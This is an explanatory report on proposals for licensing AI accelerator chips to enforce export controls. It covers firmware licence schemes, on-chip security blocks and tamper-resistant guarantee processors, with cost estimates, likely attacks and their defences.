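The idea of running AI chips under licence grew out of US export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, tightened them. In the same document it asked for proposals for technical features that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful AI models "with capabilities of concern". Chips with such features could be exempt from the controls. The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand.

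The bureau's own example limited how fast a fixed group of up to 256 accelerators could communicate with anything outside the group, and did not involve licences. The bureau also invited other hardware-based proposals, and in January 2024 two American research organisations published reports that included licensing.

### Two reports in January 2024

On 8 January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed a "security module" on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was genuine and up to date. Where the rules required an operating licence, it would also check for a current one, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. CNAS aimed the proposal mainly at owners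 who had acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement and users who refused a legally required check on what the chip was doing.

CNAS expected this to happen in stages. A firmware update could add an early version to exported chips, with the operating licence linked to the terms of the government's export licence. The next step would be tamper evidence, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. It suggested rewarding them with promises of future access to export markets, which would cost no public money.

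Ten days later the research organisation RAND published an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle repeats the heading of the bureau's request almost word for word. RAND's abstract, copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two mechanisms for limiting the uses of US-designed chips: offline licensing and a fixed set of chips like the bureau's example.

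Kulp later helped write the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues, which divides RAND's licensing scheme into licences, meters and "throttling actions" that limit or remove the capabilities of a chip without a valid licence. RAND was more open than CNAS to letting such a chip keep running slowly, and one version of its scheme cuts the chip to 1 per cent of full performance.

Both reports surveyed a range of mechanisms, but neither detailed the engineering of a particular licence scheme. Petrie took up that work in April 2024, with advice from Kulp and from Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report.

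### From start-up to zero

Petrie wanted the simplest scheme that a chip maker could deliver within a year, ideally as a firmware update to chips already sold. It had to cause approved owners only minor inconvenience while obstructing everyone else as much as possible. It also had to be easy to replace later with a stronger scheme, so the same licence file would work with a future hardware version.

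The file contains the identity of one chip, a licence number, an allowance in clock cycles, and the regulator's signature over all three. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts, secure boot first checks the firmware. The firmware then takes these steps:

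1. It looks for a licence in non-volatile memory. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any the chip has already used, and grant a reasonable allowance (a negative one fails). Its signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and then adds the allowance to the meter.
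4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Petrie recommends storing several licences so that approved users avoid longer interruptions. Suppose a chip has already used licence 41 and its owner has loaded 42 and 43. At start-up, the chip records the number 42 and begins counting use against that licence's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts, finds licence 43 and continues. It has to use the licences in order because, once it has recorded 43, it rejects 42 as too low.

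In the third step, the chip records the number before it grants the allowance, so the owner loses a licence if the power fails between the two. If the chip granted the allowance first, a power failure could leave it with no record of a licence it had already begun to use.

### What the meter should count

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and time is simple to regulate. The design only has to turn chips on or off, so a rough measure is enough. Any AI chip can count its cycles, and most probably have several clocks whose readings the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

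RAND had considered a wider range of meters. O'Gara and colleagues adapt its list, which pairs each quantity with the AI work it follows:

| What the meter counts | Work it follows |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights, intermediate results and batches of training data |
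| Data moved directly between accelerators | Training or running a model across many chips |
| Data moved over the link to the rest of the server | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading training data |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the chip is in use |

In their own description of offline licensing, a licence unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers. A licence that counted clock cycles would in effect last a fixed number of hours of use, whether the chip was computing at its peak rate or waiting for memory. With the other two meters, how long a licence lasts depends on the program. On an H100, a licence for a number of operations that lasts one day for a program doing 600 operations per byte would last nearly three days for a program doing 100. A licence for memory transfers would last about twice as long for the first program as for the second. Developers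 would have a reason to rewrite their programs to use less of whatever the chip counts.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe clock cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations in a training run. This proxy works only if the program keeps the arithmetic units about equally busy throughout. Newer chips perform more operations in each cycle, so a regulator would have to set the allowance separately for each chip model.

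Directly counting operations suits rules that set limits in operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body give each chip a budget in FLOP, so that a training run above a certain size needs renewed permission. But somebody has to decide how many 4-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, and revise the answer as developers change number formats. O'Gara and colleagues see a case for using several meters at once, because tampering with all of them consistently would be harder and regulators could shift their attention if AI development came to depend on a different resource.

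### What a restart costs

A chip with Petrie's firmware loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. If it restarts two days into a six-day licence, the other four days are gone and it needs a new licence.

To keep its remaining allowance through a restart, a chip would need rewritable memory that only the chip itself can change, and Petrie did not assume that current chips have it. Write-once fuses are unsuitable because the allowance changes constantly. Ordinary flash memory can be rewritten as often as necessary, but an owner with physical access can usually rewrite it too. Signing the stored figure would stop the owner from inventing a new one, but not from restoring an old one whose signature is still genuine.

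The same shortage affects the record of used licences, which Petrie prefers to store in the chip's limited supply of spare fuses. Every start-up and every renewal uses a new licence. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can start up or renew only about once every 18 days over a five-year life. Larger allowances would reduce the number of renewals but not restarts, and the owner would lose more unused allowance each time the power goes off.

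As a fallback for chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes tying each licence to a nonce. The chip would generate a new request at every start-up, and the regulator's system could sign requests from approved chips immediately. This would make the system more complicated and more dependent on the regulator. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 chips, every chip would need a reply before it could work again.

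A licence could instead expire on a fixed date. The CNAS working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) allows for either a time-based or a metered licence. A dated licence would survive a restart intact, and the owner would have no reason to save it up. But the chip would need a clock that keeps running without mains power and that the owner cannot turn back.

### Weaknesses and defences

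Secure boot and rollback protection are meant to stop an owner from running firmware without the licence check. On chips already sold, the owner has to install the update and advance the rollback counter, and the regulator needs evidence that the owner has done both. Attestation can provide that evidence if the chip's report includes the counter. Petrie did not know whether existing reports included it, and hoped that manufacturers could add it.

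Licensing gives the regulator some leverage to get later repairs installed, because the regulator can refuse to renew a chip's licence until the owner installs them. CNAS lists forcing security updates as one purpose of offline licensing, because the updates would also strengthen any other controls on the chip.

The record of used numbers prevents an owner from reusing a licence, but not from saving unused ones. An owner with twelve unused monthly licences for each chip could keep the chips running for a year after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Even a regulator that asks for attestation of used licences, as Petrie suggests, would have to let owners hold a few in reserve, because a restart can use one up at any moment. Each licence in reserve would make a deliberate halt take longer.

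To apply for licences, the owner must also be able to read the chip's identity number. Petrie suggests that a chip without such a number could generate one at random and store it in secure memory.

Defences for the meter and the halt are harder to specify in general because they depend on the chip's internal design, most of which is secret. Petrie recommends protecting the meter from interference by taking several readings and checking that they agree. A disagreement has to carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, which would also fall on an honest owner with a faulty sensor. The chip should compare the meter with the allowance as part of an operation that it performs often and that is difficult to disable. Petrie says only that defences for the halt will depend on the implementation, and a year later O'Gara and colleagues still listed resistance to attacks on it as a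 subject for research. Protecting the halt is the least developed part of the design, and the rest relies on it, because even a perfect licence check is useless if the chip can ignore the result.

Shared signing can protect the regulator's private key. In Petrie's example, two-thirds of an approved group would have to sign. Thieves could steal the manufacturer's firmware key, and an employee could add a hidden weakness to an official release. Petrie wanted outside auditors and researchers to test the firmware, arguing that chip makers prioritise low cost and few disruptions for customers. A bounty programme would pay people who reported flaws privately. Making the manufacturer pay the bounties would give it a reason to get the design right.

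The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) read the CNAS and RAND reports that April and was sceptical of their proposals, comparing them to the digital locks on music and films. Building the controls into hardware would make them harder to defeat, but would cost more per chip and could take up space that might otherwise hold more cores. Firmware is cheaper and more flexible, but it is prone to the same kinds of bugs as other software. Every chip runs the same firmware, so a single bug could undo the control on all of them. Rohlf wanted a design that forces attackers to defeat each chip separately, so that the effort required rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. CNAS had cited the iPhone's security processor as a similar technology that had largely resisted attack. Rohlf answered that a government trying to evade export controls would invest far more than anyone does in unlocking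 phones.

Petrie shares the concern about cheap attacks that spread, but expects that firmware licensing could make workarounds "unreliable or very expensive". Rohlf has the better argument here, because a regulator can force the repair of a flaw only on chips that still need licences, which excludes any chip whose licence check has already been defeated.

Firmware licensing therefore best suits owners who would spend little on an attack or who have a lot to lose if caught. CNAS similarly distinguished between settings in which attackers barely try, try in secret, or try openly at great expense. Petrie proposed unannounced inspections to help counter secret attacks, and presented firmware licensing as a stopgap until stronger hardware arrived in two to four years.

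### What the H100 had, and what nobody has built

Petrie rated two features as essential: firmware verification with rollback protection, and non-volatile memory that is difficult for an attacker to change. Attestation, redundant meters and tamper evidence were rated as of medium importance. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists the first essential feature. Petrie reasoned that the H100 must also have the second, because rollback protection requires secure memory to store the oldest permitted firmware version. The brief does not specify how much of that memory is free, which would determine how many licences a chip could record. In December 2024, CNAS judged that these protections on Nvidia's latest chips would probably not hold against someone with physical access.

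From this, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that a more robust version would take six. Petrie called the estimate rough because the relevant details of the chips are not public.

No chip maker is publicly known to have built the scheme in the two and a half years since, so the estimate remains untested. An outside laboratory could not easily test it, because secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The closest early demonstration protected an AI model instead of a chip. In November 2023, according to Wired (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of the model.

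Writing the firmware might be easier than getting it installed. Manufacturers could install it on new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. None of these measures would persuade an owner of smuggled chips who never expected to deal with the manufacturer or regulator again. Rohlf argued that licensing protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because buyers will turn to chips without it, including those China is working to make for itself.

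### Stopping or slowing an unlicensed chip

Petrie's chip does not compute without a licence. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, an unlicensed chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity, and the reduction can apply to all functions or only one, such as memory transfers.

Halting unlicensed chips is safer than slowing them if the aim is to deny computing power to a hostile owner. At 1 per cent of full speed, 100,000 unlicensed chips can still do the work of up to 1,000 licensed ones, and at 10 per cent, up to 10,000. Restricting only one function may be weaker still, since some programs can still run at full speed.

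An honest owner whose renewal is late has more to gain from a chip that slows instead of halting, because it can still finish a small job or save the progress of a larger one. In a big training run, this benefit mostly disappears. The chips usually exchange results after every step and all wait for the slowest, so one chip at 1 per cent speed would hold up thousands of others almost as completely as a halted chip. The slow chip might also be harder to find, because Petrie's halted chip reports an error.

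Halting a chip is also easier to enforce than slowing it. An inspector can let the licence on a sample chip expire and see whether the chip still computes anything. To check a reduced speed, the inspector would have to measure the chip's speed on several kinds of program. A slowed chip also keeps some of its value to a thief, though not much if it runs at 1 per cent of full speed. The argument for slowing is that a regulator may hesitate to withhold licences if that would shut down a company's entire computing service. A penalty that owners do not expect the regulator to use will not deter them, and a milder one may be more believable.

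Supporters also disagree about how freely anyone should use this power. Petrie thought regulators could delay licences broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. CNAS says that licensing does not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability", and does not advocate one. It wants a control that is consistent and predictable for the user. But a regulator that is free to refuse renewals can still shut chips down, though with a delay, and the user could predict its decisions only if the grounds for refusal were set in advance.

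A chip could also respond in stages, as Nvidia's virtual GPU software does, first warning the owner, then slowing down and finally halting. This would give honest owners time to sort out a late renewal, but it would delay any deliberate pause by just as long.

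## Thousands of licence checks built into one chip

A chip that runs Petrie's firmware checks its licence in one place, so one successful attack there unlocks the whole chip. In September 2025, Petrie proposed building the check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block would check its own licences, count down its own usage allowance and perform a minor task that the chip cannot work without. Petrie provides a design, cost estimates and security arguments, but no tests or prototype.

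### From random number to halt

A security block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, so the function it controls does not work. Getting it to work takes several steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. A small controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and exports them, and the owner passes them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce. The controller delivers each licence to the right block.
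4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring, and checks that the licence matches its nonce. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits.
6. At zero, the function stops until the block receives another valid licence.

The controller can be an ordinary one, like those already on Nvidia's chips, because the security of the blocks does not depend on anything outside them. An attacker who compromised the controller could stop the chip by withholding licences, but could not forge them.

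In Petrie's simplest example, the block directs data by reading the first bit of a packet's address and sending the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks could do part of an addition. Because each block does this work itself, removing it also removes the function. Designers could put blocks where signals arrive with time to spare, so that the extra circuitry does not lower the whole chip's clock speed.

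Petrie's firmware counted clock cycles, but these blocks count operations, so a licence lasts longer on a lightly used chip. Blocks in busy parts of the chip would use up their licences first. A licence intended to last a day would have to cover the most operations its block could perform in a day, or parts of a heavily used chip would stop early.

Turning off the power erases every allowance and nonce. An owner cannot save spare licences for the next start-up, as with the firmware scheme, because a licence works only with a nonce that its block has already generated. This makes a deliberate halt more predictable, but every block also needs a new licence after every restart.

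A random nonce does not identify the chip that produced it. The authoriser would therefore have to compare the number of requests with the number of chips an owner has declared, or rely partly on blocks that put an identity number in the nonce.

### The cost of 10,000 blocks

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block. Petrie chose ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and cites a processor by Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter that supports this kind of cryptography with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that comes to 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator adds little, since one published design needs 70 transistors.

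An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would use about one two-millionth of them. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent. Petrie also treats this as 0.5 per cent of the chip's area. That is approximate, because memory circuits pack transistors more tightly than logic does. The estimate also leaves out the wiring that would carry nonces and licences to and from each block.

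Ansari thinks that 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add protection against physical attacks, judging by the space such protection takes up in smartcards and payment terminals. A block that only checks public-key signatures holds no secrets, so it wouldn't need the protection that hides them, but every block would need circuits that detect interference. If the additions made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5 per cent of an H100. A designer could stay at 0.5 per cent by using 2,000 of these larger blocks.

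Petrie's estimate that a new nonce has a one in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one contains an arithmetic error. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences, not the paper's 36 trillion, which would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the corrected chance is about one in 10²⁶. Even with 36 trillion licences, the chance that any two nonces match is only about one in 500 billion. A repeat is therefore very unlikely with either total, provided that the nonces are random. To help ensure this, Petrie suggests combining bits from several sources, so that the result stays unpredictable as long as one source does.

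The number of licences is a bigger practical problem. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. That is a heavy load for keys that are supposed to stay in a few well-guarded devices and may need several parties to cooperate to use them.

Petrie estimates that each chip sends out about 10 kilobytes per renewal. At 16 bytes per nonce, this is enough for about 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Petrie expects even 10 kilobytes to worry operators of data centres with no outside network connection, because somebody could use the nonces to smuggle data out. Encrypted data looks random, so an operator inspecting the nonces could not easily distinguish it from genuine ones.

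### Why repetition favours the defender

Petrie argues that a chip full of security blocks reverses the advantage attackers usually have, which is that they need to succeed only once while the defender has to block every possible attack. The chip needs all of its essential functions, so an attacker has to get past every block without damaging the function it performs.

Suppose an attack works on 99.9 per cent of blocks and ruins the rest. It would nearly always succeed on a chip with one block, but its chance of getting past all the blocks on a chip with 10,000 would be about one in 22,000.

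Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion and no government behind it, and aims to stop such a project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the project would have to defeat 100 million blocks, and its entire budget would come to $10 per block.

An attacker might not need to disable every block. Manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with some faulty cores switched off, so a chip can lose a few cores and still be useful. Petrie also writes at one point that an attacker would have to disable "the majority" of the blocks. The proposed defence is to audit the chip's layout to confirm that every route for data or computation passes through several blocks.

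The calculation also assumes that each block has to be defeated separately. But 10,000 identical blocks share a public key, a signature algorithm and any design errors. Anyone who stole the private key or broke the signature algorithm could produce valid licences for all of them. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on the same chip.

### Blocks that rely on different things

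Some blocks could use the main design with a different signature algorithm or physical layout. Petrie also sketches three versions that each leave out something the main design relies on:

| Version | How the block recognises a new, genuine licence | What it protects against | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonce and public-key signature | Reused and forged licences | Good random numbers and a secure signature algorithm |
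| No random numbers | Block's identity number, licence counter and public-key signature | A faulty or biased random number generator | Write-once memory and the voltage to write it |
| No public-key cryptography | Random nonce and a secret key shared with the authoriser | Quantum computers that can break common signature methods | Keeping the key secret |
| No cryptography | Random nonce that selects bits from a long shared secret | Flaws in cryptographic algorithms or circuits | Keeping enough of the secret hidden |

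It is hard to verify that a generator's output is truly random, so the first alternative uses a counter instead, stored in about 2,000 antifuses per block. Several blocks would probably share an outside source for the voltage that writes the antifuses, and Petrie concedes that this source may be vulnerable. Blocks that use random nonces do not need this source, which is a reason to include both types of block.

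The version without public-key cryptography uses AES-256, a standard cipher in which both sides hold the same key. Each block therefore contains a secret that somebody might extract. Petrie would give each block its own key, so that extracting one key would unlock only one block. Quantum-resistant signature methods also exist, but Petrie notes that experts are still reviewing them.

Petrie's size estimate for this version cannot be right. It gives the AES circuit an area of 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. That area would hold only a few dozen logic gates, but even a compact AES circuit needs thousands. The claim that tens of thousands of these blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip therefore needs a new calculation.

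The version without cryptography works more like a long list of passwords. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them, which a valid licence must contain. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so Petrie would renew these blocks monthly and allows for about 100 licences over five years. These would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block imposed a one-second delay on each attempt, trying every combination would take just over a year and yield a one-month licence for one block.

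The authoriser would have to keep a copy of every such secret. If a million chips each had 1,000 of these blocks, the copies would fill about 1.25 terabytes. That is easy to store, but anyone who stole the copies could produce licences for all of those blocks.

### Tampering with the blocks

Petrie also considers a government that possesses the chips and attacks them openly. The government might know of secret weaknesses in an algorithm or have helped make the chips.

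One kind of attack briefly disturbs a circuit through its power supply or with a laser, in the hope that it will make a mistake while checking a licence. Petrie considers such attacks usually unreliable against even one circuit, and this attacker would have to succeed against thousands in different places. The blocks could also check licences at random times, so that one disturbance could not catch them all during a check. Detectors could reset a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance, but a detector that reacted to ordinary electrical noise would also stop an honest owner's chip.

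An attacker could also edit the chip's circuits, using a focused ion beam to cut or join the wiring. Petrie argues that the features of AI chips are too small for the most common circuit-editing tools. Designers could place the security circuits right beside the working ones, so that an imprecise edit would probably break both. They could also duplicate the allowance counter inside each block and put some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layer of a memory stack. A tamper-resistant enclosure around the chip would add a further barrier.

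Ansari agrees that editing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible, even for a government. But Ansari argues that spreading the blocks across the chip leaves each one physically exposed, with no single barrier to protect them all. Attackers without a government's resources could already buy tools to disturb the blocks electrically, and a very small block has little room for defences against this.

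Repeating the licence check does not help against somebody who changes the chip during design or manufacture, because one change could affect every block in a whole production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with that design.

Petrie argues for these defences but has not tested them. Other engineers have studied some of the parts. In 2014, for example, Kamil Gomina and colleagues designed and evaluated detectors for power-supply disturbances. This work makes it more likely that one well-made block would resist simple attacks. Only reasoning supports the larger claim that thousands of blocks on a working accelerator would resist a billion-dollar project.

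Ansari would accept less than complete resistance to tampering. For companies and non-state groups, getting around the control should cost more than complying with it. Tampering by governments should leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. This standard suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but evidence of tampering is of little use on a smuggled chip that no inspector will see.

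### When honest users lose their chips

Every block has to work for the chip to work properly, which burdens the owner as well as an attacker. If one block in a million were faulty, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block, or about 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000.

Petrie expects chip makers to manage this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. One common method is to switch off a faulty part and route work around it. Routing around a faulty security block would also bypass the licence check, so the manufacturer would have to switch off a whole section of the chip along with the block. A design error would be harder to deal with, because it would be in every chip and no firmware update could change the circuit.

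The public key is also part of the circuit. Petrie prefers this to writing the key after manufacture, when somebody could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. But the authoriser then could not switch existing chips to a new key after losing the old one, or make them reject a stolen key.

Besides backups, Petrie recommends hardware security modules, which sign messages without revealing the key. Different batches of chips could also have different keys, which would limit the damage from a single theft. The manufacturer would then have to alter part of the circuit pattern for each batch.

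Mixing several kinds of block protects against a broken algorithm, but it also increases the risk that lost keys will stop the chip. If each kind controls something essential, the chip needs valid licences for all of them, so it would stop if the authoriser lost the keys for any one kind.

Petrie recommends multi-day licences as protection against network outages, but they help only while the chips stay on. After a storm that cut both power and communications, a data centre could regain power and still be unable to use its chips. Staff could carry the nonces out on a storage device and bring the licences back, but another power cut in the meantime would make those licences useless.

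### Ansari's rating and the time needed

Ansari's April 2026 review uses four categories of readiness. They include "currently deployable", which means that working systems or prototypes exist; "near-term", which means that only engineering work remains; and "speculative", which means that there is no clear route to a working device.

Built-in off-switches have no prototype and are rated "requires R&D". Ansari names hardware development time as a central unresolved problem. On-chip meters and licence checks that could withstand a government with physical access to the chip have the same rating. Licence checks that build on the security features of current chips rate higher, as near-term. Remote disabling is rated "requires R&D" technically but speculative politically, because chip-importing countries would object to another state having that power.

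Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. The ratings therefore reflect how much developers have shown in public, and a working prototype could quickly change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's undated profile *James Petrie* lists "building hardware-level off-switches for AI accelerators" among Petrie's current projects at the Future of Life Institute.

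Even so, Ansari's preferred combination of methods does not include the scattered blocks. Ansari suggests adapting the counters on existing chips for domestic rules, where companies cooperate, and using a separate processor in a protective enclosure for international agreements.

Petrie hopes that licences could eventually permit only particular models or approved programs, and that the blocks could record the work they had allowed. Those features would need much more development than an on-off control, because a block that only sends packets left or right receives very little information about the program it is serving.

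Even after a prototype, years of work would remain, and the leading accelerator designers would have to agree to do it. Ansari cites CNAS estimates that on-chip controls would take five and a half to eight years in all, including four for the new chips to become widespread. Ansari warns that governments may have lost the leverage to require such chips by then. That leverage depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced processors. Accelerators sold in the meantime would have no security blocks, and nobody could add them later.

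## A separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the licence check on a separate processor next to the accelerator and seals both inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Engineers could add some versions to existing accelerators, whereas security blocks have to be part of a chip's design from the start. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, came up with the concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), including Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, described a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and ARIA commissioned a three-part series that followed in April 2025.

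Dalrymple originally imagined a bug-free, tamper-proof device that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions could not achieve this, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They therefore accepted inspections and a register of owners, and made enforcement optional. The same hardware could instead just certify what an accelerator had done, and governments would decide on any punishment.

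### The Interlock

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with its own clock, signing keys, and firmware that contains the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends making the processor's design open source, so that a government that distrusts the manufacturer can compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Ideally, the processor would have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, enough to recheck the work of one of the GPU's 192 cores.

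In the version called the Interlock, data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through the guarantee processor. Unlike a processor that only monitors the accelerator, this one can block instructions, withhold results or cut the accelerator off from other chips. The 2024 design also allows it to restrict the accelerator's power supply, which would slow the chip without isolating it. All of these limits are reversible. The accelerator's designer would not have to reveal much about how the chip works inside, because the Interlock controls what goes in and out.

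The closer the Interlock is to the arithmetic units, the more data it has to handle. On an H100, about 3 terabytes a second pass between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over the links to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second over the link to the rest of the server. The Interlock may also have to encrypt this traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take the equivalent of about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power for the memory traffic, 3 per cent for the links to other GPUs, and 0.5 per cent for the link to the rest of the server, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

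For outside developers, they favour putting the Interlock in the network interface controller (NIC), which connects an accelerator to the data-centre network. Operators can already replace one maker's NIC with another's. But a NIC carries only part of the traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over links that bypass the NIC. An Interlock there could break up a training run that spans many racks, but the GPUs within each rack could presumably keep working together unless the Interlock also controlled their power or another data path.

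### Compared with changing the firmware

Petrie's 2024 licence scheme needed only new firmware, which is still the quickest option. Petrie and Aarne compare it with adding hardware to existing accelerators and with building the guarantee processor into new ones:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware alone | Needs no new hardware | Relies on whatever protection the chip already has |
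| Added guarantee processor | Outsiders can build and audit it | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Built-in guarantee processor | Hardest to bypass | Slowest to arrive |

Firmware on the main chip has one security advantage over an added processor, because signals that never leave the chip are difficult to tamper with. But outside auditors would struggle to confirm how the firmware behaves if the chip's design is secret. Secure boot is also vulnerable to physical attacks if the chip lacks defences such as repeated checks.

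If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, somebody could divert accelerators from the supply chain before it is installed. The 2024 report suggests pairing the two cryptographically, so that each accelerator works only with its own guarantee processor. That would require the accelerator designer's cooperation, and adding a separate processor was partly meant to avoid needing it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into all leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise warns that chips with few or no guarantees would keep running for years.

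A compromise is also possible without new hardware. The firmware would require a licence, and the authoriser would renew it only after auditors had received evidence from monitoring software that the owner had followed the rules. The chip would then only have to enforce the licence, while people judged whether the owner had complied.

### Licences for all work or only for large computations

A flexHEG device could require an operating licence for any use, as Petrie's firmware does, or a licence only for riskier work, such as a very large training run. The authoriser might grant this narrower licence after an audit of the developer, or sign approval for a single run. Either kind of licence would lapse unless the authoriser renewed it.

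The narrower licence gives the authoriser less power, because a refusal would block a company's large training run without stopping its other services. This licence also requires much more from the hardware, because one accelerator's small part of an enormous run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors would have to send each other signed records of how much computation had gone into the data they exchanged, as they would for a quota on total computation.

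Petrie and colleagues suggest that baseline rules, which permit some work without a licence, could cover what most chips do. If authorities signed popular models as safe, only people who wanted to develop new models or run other programs would apply for a licence. But the dangers of a model may become clear only long after its release, and the authorities could not then withdraw their approval.

A licence can force owners to install new rules as well as security updates. It would state the oldest firmware version allowed, and the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if its own firmware was older. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links, which bring licences in and let nothing out, to make more frequent renewal easier for data centres cut off from outside networks. Such a link could not carry a nonce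 to the authoriser, so the licences would need numbers or dates instead.

Dated licences are more practical here than in the firmware scheme. The enclosure already needs a battery and sensors, and these would also protect a clock that keeps running when the mains power is off.

### What the enclosure detects, and what it does

The enclosure would contain a fine pattern of conductors, and sensors would measure the pattern's electrical resistance or capacitance. Drilling or cutting through the wall would change the reading. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, disturbances in the power supply and sudden changes in temperature. Using several independent groups of sensors would avoid a single point of failure.

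When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys. This protects confidential data and stops the chip from signing reports, but the accelerator might still compute. A scheme meant to limit the accelerator's use therefore has to disable it permanently before anyone can remove the limit. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways:

- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
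- Thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the chip could close, leaving its circuits unable to work. The chip's designers would have to include them from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical parts. This is the most experimental option and raises safety concerns of its own.

Manufacturers have protected small security processors with such enclosures for decades. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for this kind of hardware. None had been publicly broken, though an older IBM model had. But an AI accelerator gives off far more heat than these processors, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and the enclosure has to release that heat without leaving an opening for tools. One proposed solution is a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second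 loop at the enclosure wall.

False alarms are expensive because they permanently disable the chip. The 2024 report sets a tolerable false-alarm rate as a design goal but gives no figure, because the rate depends on how engineers calibrate the sensors. A GPU's high temperatures may upset that calibration. If the sensors wrongly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100. The 2024 design also treats a loss of battery power as tampering, so a flat battery could permanently disable a working accelerator. An enemy might also try to set off the alarms deliberately. The 2025 design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

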